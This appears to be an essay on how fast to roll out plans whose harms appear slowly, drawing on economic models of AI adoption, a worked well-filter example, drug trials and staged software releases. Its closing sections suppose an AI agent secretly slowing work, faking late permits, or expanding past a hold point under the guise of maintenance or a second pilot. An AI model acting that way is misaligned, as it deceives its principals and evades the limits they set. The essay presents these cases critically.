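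There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people would pay much less if it meant giving up a year's chance to learn more. Waiting sometimes won't change the decision, so option value is a reason to check whether it would.

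### Does the evidence come from time or from use?

The example assumed that people would learn about the soil even if nobody ploughed. In the 1980s the economist Myrick Freeman objected that some information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, and gave the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. They thought people usually learn about environmental damage through separate research instead.

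They also asked how much development the information requires. Suppose that only ploughing can reveal whether the soil holds, but that ploughing 1% of the district is enough. The government would then gain 0.2 in the first decade and an average of 59.7 afterwards, because it would lose only 1% of the land if the soil blew away. The total is 59.9, almost the same as if the government had learned about the soil without ploughing, and well above the 48 from ploughing everything. So even when people can learn about something only by using it, it doesn't follow that they should use it widely.

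Recent work on AI has repeated this dispute as one between "learning by waiting" and "learning by doing." Learning by waiting means keeping the scale of use the same and finding out about harm as time passes, while learning by doing means finding out about it by expanding use.

### When time alone brings the evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider only learning by waiting. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster strikes at a random time and some of the sectors already using it can't switch back. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

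Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the hidden danger exists. In one numerical example, the chance that it exists starts at 20%, and if it does exist, the disaster takes 20 years on average to happen. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Gradual adoption is best in this model because a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others. A sector should switch once its expected gain outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Sectors with little potential damage reach that point first, and riskier ones follow as the danger looks less likely. Adoption usually also accelerates, because expected damage is proportional to the chance of danger. When that chance halves, sectors with roughly twice as much potential damage can switch.

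A technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly. In the example, a technology that improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one reaches every sector after about 40 years, while one that improves 1.8 points faster takes almost 60. The faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster, and that damage would keep growing in the sectors that couldn't switch back. Its long-run gains are also so large that a delay of a few years would lose only a small part of them.

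By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower-improving one after about 18. The faster-improving technology starts earlier because it soon becomes much more useful than the old one, but it then spreads more slowly. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also limits the result to damages that are large and proportional to productivity. Damage grows with productivity when a more powerful pump drains groundwater faster, but not when a better water filter removes more germs without releasing more metal.

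The exact dates depend on assumptions such as a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back, so they aren't forecasts. A bigger limitation for slow harm is that evidence in the model arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume this mostly for simplicity, and grant that early adoption may help people learn. If the health ministry fitted no filters, for example, it might never find out that they leak.

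### When only use brings the evidence

Gans (2024) reverses this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it. Adopting it in half of them gives a 50% chance, and adopting it in all of them makes discovery certain.

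Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage of 30. The average result is a loss of 0.5 (10 − 0.35 × 30), so a planner who could never learn more would never start. The table shows the average total over both periods when the planner can learn from use, without discounting the future.

| Use in the first period | If the planner can withdraw the technology | If nobody can withdraw it |
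|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1.0 |
| Full | 6.0 | −1.0 |

If the planner can withdraw the technology, full use is best. It loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but then the planner knows the truth and has a 65% chance of gaining 10. If nobody can withdraw it, full use is a bad choice, because there is a 35% chance of a net loss of 20 in the second period. Starting at about half scale is then better than either extreme.

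These results agree with Gans's general conclusions. Learning by doing favours faster adoption when people can reverse it. When they can't, an optimistic planner should start more cautiously than if there were nothing to learn, and a mildly pessimistic one should try a technology they would otherwise reject. Gans (2025), the published version, also concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly when adoption is reversible.

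Gans also gives practical reasons for doubting that laboratory research can replace real-world use. Laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave in much the same way outside the laboratory, but they can't easily show how millions of people will change their behaviour. For example, AI that writes essays may make students less motivated at first and later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial in one class would probably miss the later effect.

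*The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in Project Syndicate, accepts that a pause may be advisable but prefers more small-scale experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit it. It also calls for institutions and infrastructure that make AI adoption easier to reverse. It doesn't argue for maximum speed everywhere, and in practice its position is closer to Fisher and Hanemann's than the word "acceleration" suggests.

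### How much use is enough?

In Gans's model, the last tenth of use adds as much to the chance of discovery as the first tenth. But for many kinds of damage, almost everything can be learned from the first few hundred sites. The table shows the chance that at least one filter reveals the fault if the ministry fits a group of filters all at once and then waits the four years of M.

| Filters fitted | One filter in 100 shows damage | One filter in 5,000 shows damage | Harm begins only at 4,000 filters |
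|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 2% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 4,000 | Almost 100% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 100% |

The ministry needs some filters in use to start the four-year wait, but fitting more during that time teaches it very little about the leak. If one filter in 100 shows damage, fitting 9,700 more after the first 300 raises the chance of finding the fault by at most five percentage points and brings the evidence forward by no more than a few days or weeks.

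Crews might also find that a bolt rusts within months or that villagers bypass the filter because the water comes out too slowly. A fast rollout would reveal more of these early problems. But solving them could make the ministry more confident about the filter in general, even though it has learned nothing about how the filter performs in year five.

Scale matters much more if the damage is rare or has a threshold. For example, a trial of the pricing software at isolated German petrol stations would have shown no harm. Gans's argument is strongest for cases like this, though a regulator could still have tested the software at every station in a few towns without letting it spread across the country.

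Gans's planner also learns whether there is harm by the end of the first period. If the harm took three periods to appear, full use in the numerical example would lose an average of 1.5 before anyone knew, instead of 0.5. That could still be worthwhile if many good periods followed, but a trial large enough to reveal the harm would reveal it just as soon, with a small fraction of the loss.

### Scale and time together

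In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) present a model in which people learn about a technology both as time passes and as its use expands. They assume that the scale of use can never fall, so expanding it risks locking in a dangerous technology. But waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

Brief large-scale use and long small-scale use can each miss the same harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention a side effect that becomes visible "only after enough physical time has passed". Suppose the ministry has 100 filters that are ten years old and 9,900 that are one year old, all in use since they were new. If one filter in 5,000 shows damage after four years, the new filters can't show it yet, and the old group has only a 2% chance of containing a case. Ten thousand filters in use for ten years would probably reveal it. Expanding faster wouldn't provide that evidence, and neither would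 watching the original hundred for longer.

They then ask how a regulator should control a firm that runs such a technology. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's growth in each period and changes with the evidence. Below the cap, the firm chooses its own pace and pays no penalty. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows.

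The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much it likes risk, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result for society. In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society more than the adaptive speed limit. Under this limit, a firm that knows no more than the regulator can do no worse for society than the regulator's own plan. If the firm stops below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, society gains from that caution too.

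The second theorem is about keeping the rule in place. A firm that expects the government to give way may push ahead and wait for the rules to change. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. The proof covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales, a harmless restriction for something like wells.

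Neither theorem shows that slow is better than fast. If the regulator's best plan were to reach full scale on the first day, the speed limit would allow it. The theorems also assume that the regulator starts with reasonable odds, can see how far use has spread and can enforce the cap. Most importantly for state plans, they protect society from an operator that is too fond of risk but not from a regulator that is, such as Khrushchev, who would have set a very high speed limit on ploughing.

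Koh and Sanguanmoo also note that slow growth gives people time to develop remedies, which helps even if nobody learns anything new about the harm. But looking back from June 2026, they think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about harms that appear quickly, but three years without visible damage is much weaker evidence about a harm that takes ten years to appear.

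If a pause is worthwhile, it is often best to pause early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development for safety research now with pausing later. Pausing now is best if the research is equally productive at every stage and its findings stay useful. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make research more productive, early findings would have gone out of date, and the extra protection outweighs the risks people run in the meantime. Findings about the wells would go out of date if the ministry kept changing the filter, so a long trial should use the design the ministry intends to fit everywhere.

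### Damage that may already be on its way

The absence of visible harm is weaker evidence of safety after a fast rollout than after a slow one. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, show this for plans that, on passing an unknown limit, trigger a disaster that arrives after a random delay. They calculate the chance that past expansion has already triggered a disaster, which they call the "legacy of the past".

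Suppose two regions pump the same amount of groundwater and neither has seen any damage. At first, there was a 20% chance that this amount would exceed what the rock could bear, in which case a collapse would follow after ten years on average. One region increased its pumping steadily over 20 years, and its chance of a coming collapse is now about 10%. The other region made the whole increase in the past year, and its chance is still about 19%.

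The planner's next step depends on whether cutting back would reduce the eventual damage. If it would, a planner with a high legacy should reduce use for a while and return to the earlier level if nothing happens. If cutting back would achieve little, Liski and Salanié find that a higher legacy is a reason to expand further and enjoy the benefits while they last. Expanding for this reason makes sense only when the threat is a single disaster whose size hardly depends on how far the plan has gone. With asbestos, every additional worker who breathes the dust adds to the damage, so a high chance of trouble is a strong reason to stop.

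Discounting gives delayed harm less weight, so a principal who accepts discounting could take more risks with slow harm than with quick harm, even if the same number of people eventually fall ill.

### The people who go without

If a plan is good, every year of waiting harms the people it would have helped. Gans lists better cancer detection, tools for disabled people and self-driving vehicles for older people among the benefits that a pause in AI would delay. Some plans also stop damage that is already happening. The OECD points out that postponing action on global warming avoids spending that could not be recovered later, but also allows warming that may be irreversible.

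The losses from delay are easy to overlook. A villager with a stomach infection doesn't know that a filter would have prevented it, so she doesn't complain about the delay. A fair comparison has to count both her and the villager whose filter releases metal.

Suppose the ministry fits 300 filters as a trial and could use AI agents to fit the other 9,700 within a year. As before, a faulty filter starts to release metal after four years, and D + R is two years. Crews then remove the filters in the order they fitted them and at the same pace. The table covers the 9,700 wells outside the trial.

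| When the ministry starts fitting the rest | If the filter is sound | If the filter is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | No delay | Four clean years at each well, then two toxic ones |
| After two years | Loses 19,400 well-years of clean water | Four clean years at each well, no toxic ones |
| After six years | Loses 58,200 well-years of clean water | Crews never fit the rest, so no clean or toxic years |

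Waiting two years is enough to prevent all the poisoning outside the trial. The trial filters begin to leak in year four, and the ministry starts removing filters in year six, when the main group has been in use for only four years. Waiting longer would deprive villages of clean water without preventing any more harm. The head start only has to cover D + R, not the whole stopping lag. If AI cut D + R to ten weeks, a ten-week head start would be enough, so faster detection and removal can make the necessary wait much shorter.

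Whether even a two-year wait is worthwhile depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do. Compared with starting immediately, waiting means losing 19,400 clean well-years if the filter is sound and preventing 19,400 toxic ones if it is faulty. With a 10% chance of a fault, waiting is better if a toxic year does more than nine times as much harm as a clean year does good. With a 1% chance, the harm has to be more than 99 times as great. The ministry should probably start at once if the filter is a familiar one made of well-tested materials, but wait if it uses a new material that might release a severe poison.

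If the filters did their damage from the first day, as asbestos does, removing them in year six would be too late. The ministry would then have to wait the full six years to protect the other villages, and if the filters turned out to be safe, it would have withheld clean water for three times as long. Waiting sacrifices the most benefit when harm is slow to appear and impossible to undo, which is also when a mistake does the most damage.

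### Which facts decide?

The models' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the models describe different kinds of harm. Four earlier cases show how much the best pace depends on the kind of harm.

| Plan | What wider use could reveal | When harm could appear | Could people undo it? | Pace that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | More examples of flattery | Within days | The model, yes; its effects on users are less certain | Fast, after a trial of a few weeks |
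| German pricing software | A harm that needs both stations in an area | After about a year | Mostly, by changing the software | All stations in a few towns first |
| Virgin Lands | More soil types, which test farms could also cover | From under one year to six or more | Very slowly | Slow, starting with some farms on each soil |
| Asbestos insulation | Cases of rarer diseases | After decades for the cancers | No | Little use until other evidence shows that it is safe |

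The most useful thing to find out is whether the harm would appear in a small group, given enough time. If it would, people learn almost nothing more about it by expanding beyond that group, and the remaining question is how the losses from waiting compare with the likely damage. If the harm would appear only with wide use, a small trial can give false reassurance, and there is a real case for expanding to learn, provided people can reverse the expansion.

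Neither approach works well for harm that is rare, slow and irreversible. A small trial would probably miss it, and by the time wide use revealed it, thousands of people would already have been exposed. A principal then has to rely on whatever can be predicted from chemistry, animal studies or similar materials, and may reasonably limit the plan's total size as well as its speed.

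## How can a rollout be paced to the lag?

If a small group of sites would reveal a harm in time, a principal can build fast and still wait for the evidence. For example, crews can quickly fit a few hundred filters, the ministry can wait until a fault could have shown, and crews can then quickly fit the rest. This wait is a hold point, a planned stop at which a rollout may not expand until specified evidence is in.

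### Six steps

1. List the ways the plan could do harm, including any that need a drought, heavy use or many sites.
2. Estimate M and D for each one from chemistry, laboratory tests or similar plans elsewhere. A range is good enough.
3. Choose a pilot large enough to show the harm, covering the different conditions in the full plan.
4. Pick the pilot sites at random and leave the others untreated for comparison.
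5. Hold the plan at that size for at least the longest M + D on the list, counted from the last pilot site. Write down beforehand which findings would let the plan grow and which would end it.
6. Expand as fast as crews can work, and keep watching the pilot sites, which will always be the oldest.

Step 5 leaves out R because the plan doesn't grow while officials make up their minds.

If each site has a probability p of showing the harm, a pilot of n sites has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of showing it at least once. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. The pilot therefore needs about 300 filters if one in 100 shows damage, and about 15,000 if one in 5,000 does, which is more than the number of wells in the plan.

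Suppose AI agents organise a pilot of 300 filters in a month. The ministry then waits five years, the sum of M (four years) and D (one year), and crews fit the other 9,700 in a year.

| Schedule | Finished, if the filter is sound | Average wait for a filter | Filters fitted by the halt, if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace, as before AI | 10 years | 5 years | 6,100 |
| Everything at once | 1 year | 6 months | 10,000 |
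| Pilot, five-year hold, fast expansion | 6.1 years | 5.4 years | 300, if the pilot reveals the fault |

The paced schedule finishes almost four years before the old one and exposes about a twentieth as many wells to a fault. But the average village waits slightly longer for its filter, because nearly all villages get theirs only after the hold.

Fast execution makes a five-year hold practical. If the main rollout still went at 1,000 wells a year, the hold would push the finish to nearly year 15, and few ministers would accept that. But the agents' speed also makes the hold tempting to skip, because the ministry could finish in a year without it.

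The pilot also has a 5% chance of missing the fault, in which case crews fit all 10,000 filters. Counting that chance, a faulty filter would reach about 780 wells on average. A pilot of about 450 would lower the average to roughly 550, because the smaller chance of a miss outweighs the extra filters in the pilot.

### What can go wrong with the pilot

The figure of 300 applies only if a single case is unmistakable. Suppose instead that one village in 100 gets the same illness anyway, and the filter raises this to two in 100. A pilot of 300 would then produce about six cases instead of the usual three, which could easily be chance. The ministry would need well over 1,000 filters in the pilot to have a good chance of telling the difference, even if it compared them with every other well in the country.

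The pilot sites also have to resemble the sites that come later. In the Virgin Lands, light soils eroded within a year, so a three-year pilot on heavy soil alone would have missed that erosion.

If the ministry underestimates M, the hold ends too soon. For example, if the filters actually lasted six years before leaking, crews would finish the expansion at about the time the first pilot filter leaked. The pilot's five-year head start would still leave time to remove the newer filters before they leaked too.

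The minimum head start for removable filters is two years (D + R), so a shorter hold could finish the whole plan in about three years. But that leaves almost no margin if removal goes slowly, so it is reasonable only if someone has also tested the removal.

### Drug trials

Drug regulators already set pilot sizes and waiting times in much this way. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with Japan and the United States, covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no more than 3%, by the 3/p rule.

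These numbers suit an M of weeks or months, because most known reactions first appear within a few months of treatment. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. They should be larger or longer when evidence from animal studies or related drugs suggests that harm could appear late, so the length of the wait depends partly on what people can predict.

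Later surveillance, which is supposed to catch the rest, is slow. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied drugs that at least one country had withdrawn. For those launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first published report of a reaction, three years from that report to the first withdrawal, and ten years from launch to withdrawal. (Medians of separate intervals need not add up.) About 39% of all the drugs were withdrawn in only one country.

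Drugs whose reactions came to light sooner did not leave the market any sooner after the report. Similarly, faster detection did little to improve the response to methane alerts. The drug data show that R can be several years even in a field with specialised regulators, published case reports and a product that a country can simply take off the market. The sample contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it doesn't show how often approved drugs turn out to be harmful.

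A hold point before expansion avoids most of this problem. A drug company needs permission to move from a trial to general sale, so if officials are slow, the company has to wait. Once a drug is approved, it stays on sale until officials act, so a delay in withdrawing a harmful drug hurts patients.

### Staged software releases

Software companies often release a new version to a few users first, compare them with everyone else, and then expand. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the small group a canary and gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If that version handles only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%, and a computer can restore the old version automatically.

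This works well when M is minutes or hours, though even then it can miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Staff at Google and Waze, which makes a navigation app, report in *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) that Waze expects the method to prevent about a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice.

Google advises teams to consider their release pace when they choose how long to test. A team that releases a new version every day can't test each one for a week if it runs one test at a time, and running several at once makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem. Matching test length to release pace is sensible for software that fails quickly, but it would be a bad rule for harm that appears slowly, because the faster AI agents produced new plans, the shorter each plan's test would be.

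A hold point protects only against the changes it covers. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, describes two of its own failures in *Code Orange* (2025). The company released new software in stages, but changes to settings reached its network worldwide within seconds. One such change disrupted the network for over two hours in November 2025, and another for about 25 minutes in December.

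In the December case, engineers were rightly releasing the main change gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. Cloudflare explains that they switched the tool off through the settings system, which didn't release changes in stages, and that this minor change caused the outage. An AI agent under a hold point could make the same mistake without any bad intent. For example, an agent that may not fit more filters but may sign maintenance contracts might replace old parts at another 2,000 wells with the new filter and treat that as maintenance.

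### Scott's four rules

At the end of his book, Scott offers four rules for making large plans less dangerous: planners should take small steps, favour reversibility, plan on surprises and plan on human inventiveness.

Scott's rule about small steps is the closest to a hold point. He says planners should assume that they can't know the consequences in advance, and should "take a small step, stand back, observe" before planning the next one. He doesn't say how long to observe, perhaps because in his cases even a small step took people months. AI agents could take a small step every week. With a stopping lag of six years, they would take about 300 steps before the first one produced any evidence, and together those steps could be as large as any Soviet plan.

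A reversible plan is quicker to repair and does less harm if it is halted late, but reversibility can't help people who have already breathed in asbestos. Planning on surprises is for harm that nobody listed in step 1. Scott suggests preparing farmland so that it can grow several crops, and the openings that Huang Wanli wanted at the base of the Sanmenxia dam would have served the same purpose.

Planning on human inventiveness means assuming that people who join later will find ways to improve the design. This rule could shorten both D and R, because a villager who maintains her own filter may notice a problem and fix it before any official hears of it. That benefit could be lost if AI agents do all the maintenance as well as the building.

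| Practice | Lag it suits | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | M of weeks to about a year | Rare reactions, and those that take years |
| Surveillance after approval | Long M | None in principle, but people are already exposed and action is slow |
| Staged software releases | M of minutes to days | Slow effects on users, and changes that bypass the stages |
| Small steps | Any M, if each pause is long enough | Slow harm, when the steps follow quickly |
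| Reversibility | Long D and R | Damage that happens before the reversal |

### A pilot needs a rule for ending it

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying earns money at once but ties the company to current technology. A pilot costs a little and builds skills that make later deployment more profitable. Waiting is free, but the company learns nothing about its own work.

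Whether to deploy now, run a pilot or wait depends on how much later AI progress the installed system can absorb. In one example, with invented units, if the system absorbs 20%, deploying now is worth −0.098, a pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014. If it absorbs 80%, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is by far the best option. Faster AI progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment but start a pilot sooner.

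Tewari, who works for an investment firm focused on AI, wants companies to wait for better technology, not for evidence of harm. The two aims can conflict. After a five-year hold, the ministry may be able to buy a better filter, but its evidence will be about the old one, so it may need another pilot if it switches.

Two of the paper's conclusions still apply when harm is slow to appear. A pilot is worth running only if its lessons hold at full scale. It also needs observable conditions for going ahead and for giving up, which the paper calls exercise discipline. Without them, a pilot can drag on for years or become the full rollout by default.

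The model has only two periods, assumes the amount learned from a pilot is known in advance, and leaves out harm to anyone but the company. It can't be used to work out how long a hold should last.

### Plan slowly, build quickly

Pacing should not mean doing everything slowly, because building projects that take longer tend to run further over budget. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, compared forecast and actual costs for 101 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels that took less than 13 years from decision to opening. Each additional year was associated with an average of 4.6 more percentage points of cost overrun, or 3.3 points after adjusting for the project's region of the world. A separate study of 78 Dutch projects, *Different Cost Performance* (2013), found 3.7 points a year.

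How long a project took explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns among the 101 projects. Some of the link probably exists because projects that hit trouble take longer and cost more. But the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that building slowly is enough to make a project safe.

The same researchers don't recommend rushing the plan. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, warns that shortening the planning phase leads to failure. In the interview *Megaprojects and getting big things done with Bent Flyvbjerg*, Peter and Flyvbjerg contrast two buildings. The designers of the Empire State Building planned for almost a year, and crews then built it in about 18 months, 17% under budget. The government ordered work on the Sydney Opera House to begin before the drawings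 were ready because it feared that a new government would cancel the project. Workers later had to dynamite parts of the structure, and the project went 1,400% over budget.

A school-building programme in Nepal comes closest to the six steps. Flyvbjerg (2021) describes in *Four Ways to Scale Up* how he helped to plan 20,000 schools and classrooms, using three basic designs for different slopes. The planners finished the designs before construction began. Builders covered 19 districts in the first year, used that experience in the next districts, and reached all 75 by 2004, years ahead of schedule.

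The planners also made the buildings resistant to earthquakes, at little extra cost. A pilot could hardly have shown the need for this, because the next major earthquake came in 2015, more than ten years after the programme ended. The planners had to rely on prediction, which seems to have been right, though Flyvbjerg gives no figures on how the schools held up.

This evidence is mostly about cost and time, which people know by opening day or soon after. It supports fast work before and after a hold point, but it can't show whether the hold is worthwhile. AI agents fit the pattern well in one respect, because they can test hundreds of versions of a plan on a computer while changes are still cheap.

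### When pacing doesn't work

Some harm appears only at full scale. In Nepal, the planners expected that starting all the schools at once would overheat the country's small economy, and a trial in one district could not have revealed this. If the filters did harm only above 4,000 wells, the ministry could add a second five-year hold at 5,000, which would spare the other half of the wells. But the whole plan would then take about 11 years, longer than it did before AI.

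Other harm takes longer to appear than any government will wait. Even a five-year hold lasts about as long as a parliamentary term in many countries, so the minister who accepts the delay may not be in office when it ends. Nobody will hold back a building material for the 40 years that mesothelioma takes to appear. For such long lags, a shorter hold combined with proxies is better than nothing, and a permanent limit on the plan's size may do more good than any schedule.

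Rivals may also refuse to wait. In Tewari's example, the pilot is better than immediate deployment by 0.215. If the company loses more than that from customers leaving while it waits, it should deploy at once, even though the system will then absorb little of the progress made later. A rule that binds all competitors, such as the adaptive speed limit, removes some of this pressure. The problem is much smaller for plans like the wells, since no other ministry is competing to fit the filters.

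Emergencies are the hardest case. If children are dying from the water now, a five-year hold could kill more people than a faulty filter would. US regulators sometimes approve cancer drugs on early evidence for this reason. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counts 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020. Regulators later took some safety action on 36 of them, typically after about two years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market because of safety problems, so the risk may well have been reasonable for patients with few other options.

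But people also take dangerous shortcuts in emergencies. Cloudflare's engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw when they caused the December outage. A ministry in a hurry can still limit the risk by using an older filter with a long record, if there is one. Otherwise it can choose at random which wells get filters first, so that they can be compared with the wells still waiting, and have crews ready to remove the filters.

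### What an obedient agent can do

An AI agent can help with any of this without overriding its principal. When the ministry asks it to fit 10,000 filters as fast as possible, it can first state the lag it expects. It might report that no test of the filter's lining has lasted more than three years, that a leak would probably take about four years to appear, and that crews would finish the whole plan three years before then.

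Such a statement gives a date before which the absence of damage is very weak evidence that a plan is safe. Khrushchev's record harvest in 1956 counted as proof that his critics were wrong. That argument would have been harder to make if the planning documents had said that erosion on heavier soils would likely start around 1960. Khrushchev might have ignored the documents, as he ignored other warnings. But an agent can add an estimate like this to every plan with very little effort, including the thousands of ordinary plans that no critic examines.

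The agent can also draft a staged version and set it beside the fast one, showing how much clean water each would forgo and how much risk each carries. If the ministry still chooses the fast plan, a faithful agent carries it out, provided it is lawful. If the agent secretly slowed the work or pretended that permits were late, it would be deceiving the ministry. It could also be wrong about the filter, and nobody could check its reasons.

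If the ministry adopts a hold point, the agent should follow its purpose as well as its wording. It shouldn't start a second "pilot" of 2,000 wells, fit the filters under another budget, or treat a manager's request to get ahead as permission to expand. It can spend the five years following up the pilot wells and preparing contracts so crews can start on the day the hold ends. But signing those contracts early would create pressure to go ahead whatever the evidence showed.

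### Who may lift a hold point?

An obedient agent will expand the plan if someone with the right authority tells it to, so the protection a hold point offers depends on the rules about who has that authority. If the minister who wants the filters finished before an election can lift the hold just by telling the agent to continue, it offers little more protection than a warning. The Sydney government started early so that its successors couldn't turn back, and fast agents would make that much easier.

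The decision should rest with someone who gains nothing from speed, such as a regulator, an audit office or a committee of parliament. For the same reason, a drug company can't approve its own drug. Whoever decides also needs direct access to the pilot data. Australia's Ombudsman had to rely on what officials told him about Robodebt, and they misled him.

An independent body may be too cautious, though, because people will blame it if a well is poisoned but not if a filter arrives late. One remedy is to give the body a deadline, perhaps two months after the stated evidence is in, to give reasons for a longer hold. If it gives none, the expansion begins. If nobody has collected the evidence, the hold stays.

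Lifting a hold early in an emergency calls for stricter rules. Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures that give certain people additional powers in a crisis. A ministry could similarly name in advance who may lift a hold, require written reasons, and limit how many more wells they can approve at a time. Cloudflare also found that its own security rules had kept staff from the tools they needed to repair the network. A hold point should restrict only growth, so that crews can stop work or remove a filter without waiting for permission.

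Software can enforce much of this. The ordering system can limit purchases to 300 filters until the independent body approves the rest, so an agent that misreads its instructions can't buy more. But a leader can remove such a hold point at will if no independent body can stop him, as was the case with Khrushchev in the Soviet Union in 1954.
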